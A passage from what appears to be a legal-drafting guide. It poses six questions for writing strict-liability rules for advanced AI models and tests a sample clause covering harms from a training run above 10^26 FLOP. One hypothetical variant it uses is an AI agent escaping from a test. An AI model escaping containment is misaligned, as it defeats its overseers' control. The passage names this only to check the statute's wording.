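1. **Conduct.** Does the verb still describe what the defendant did if someone steals the weights, or if an agent escapes from a test? "Releasing" fails in both variants.
2. **Actor.** Can B, C and D each tell whether the rule covers them? Several US senators want liability for both makers and users of advanced models, as Grande (2026), in *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, reports. A statute with that aim has to define both groups.
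3. **Model.** Does B's altered version count, and whose compute goes into the total?
4. **Harm.** Are corrupted records property? Does the rule cover the cost of restoring computer systems?
5. **End date.** Which event starts the period, and must the use of the model or the injury fall within it?
6. **Payment.** If B is insolvent, does A or the hospital group bear B's share?

A drafter can then try the wording on the original accident and both variants. Take this clause:

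> A person that begins a training run intended to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP is strictly liable for bodily injury, property damage and the reasonable cost of restoring computer systems and data, if anyone causes them by operating the model, a copy or a modified version during the run or within ten years after it ends. That person is liable for the whole loss but may seek contribution from others who are liable.

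A pays in all three cases, including a test during training. But the clause doesn't cover a company that buys the finished model from A in bankruptcy and publishes the weights. Adding "or acquires the unpublished weights of a model trained in such a run" after "10²⁶ FLOP" would make the buyer liable too.
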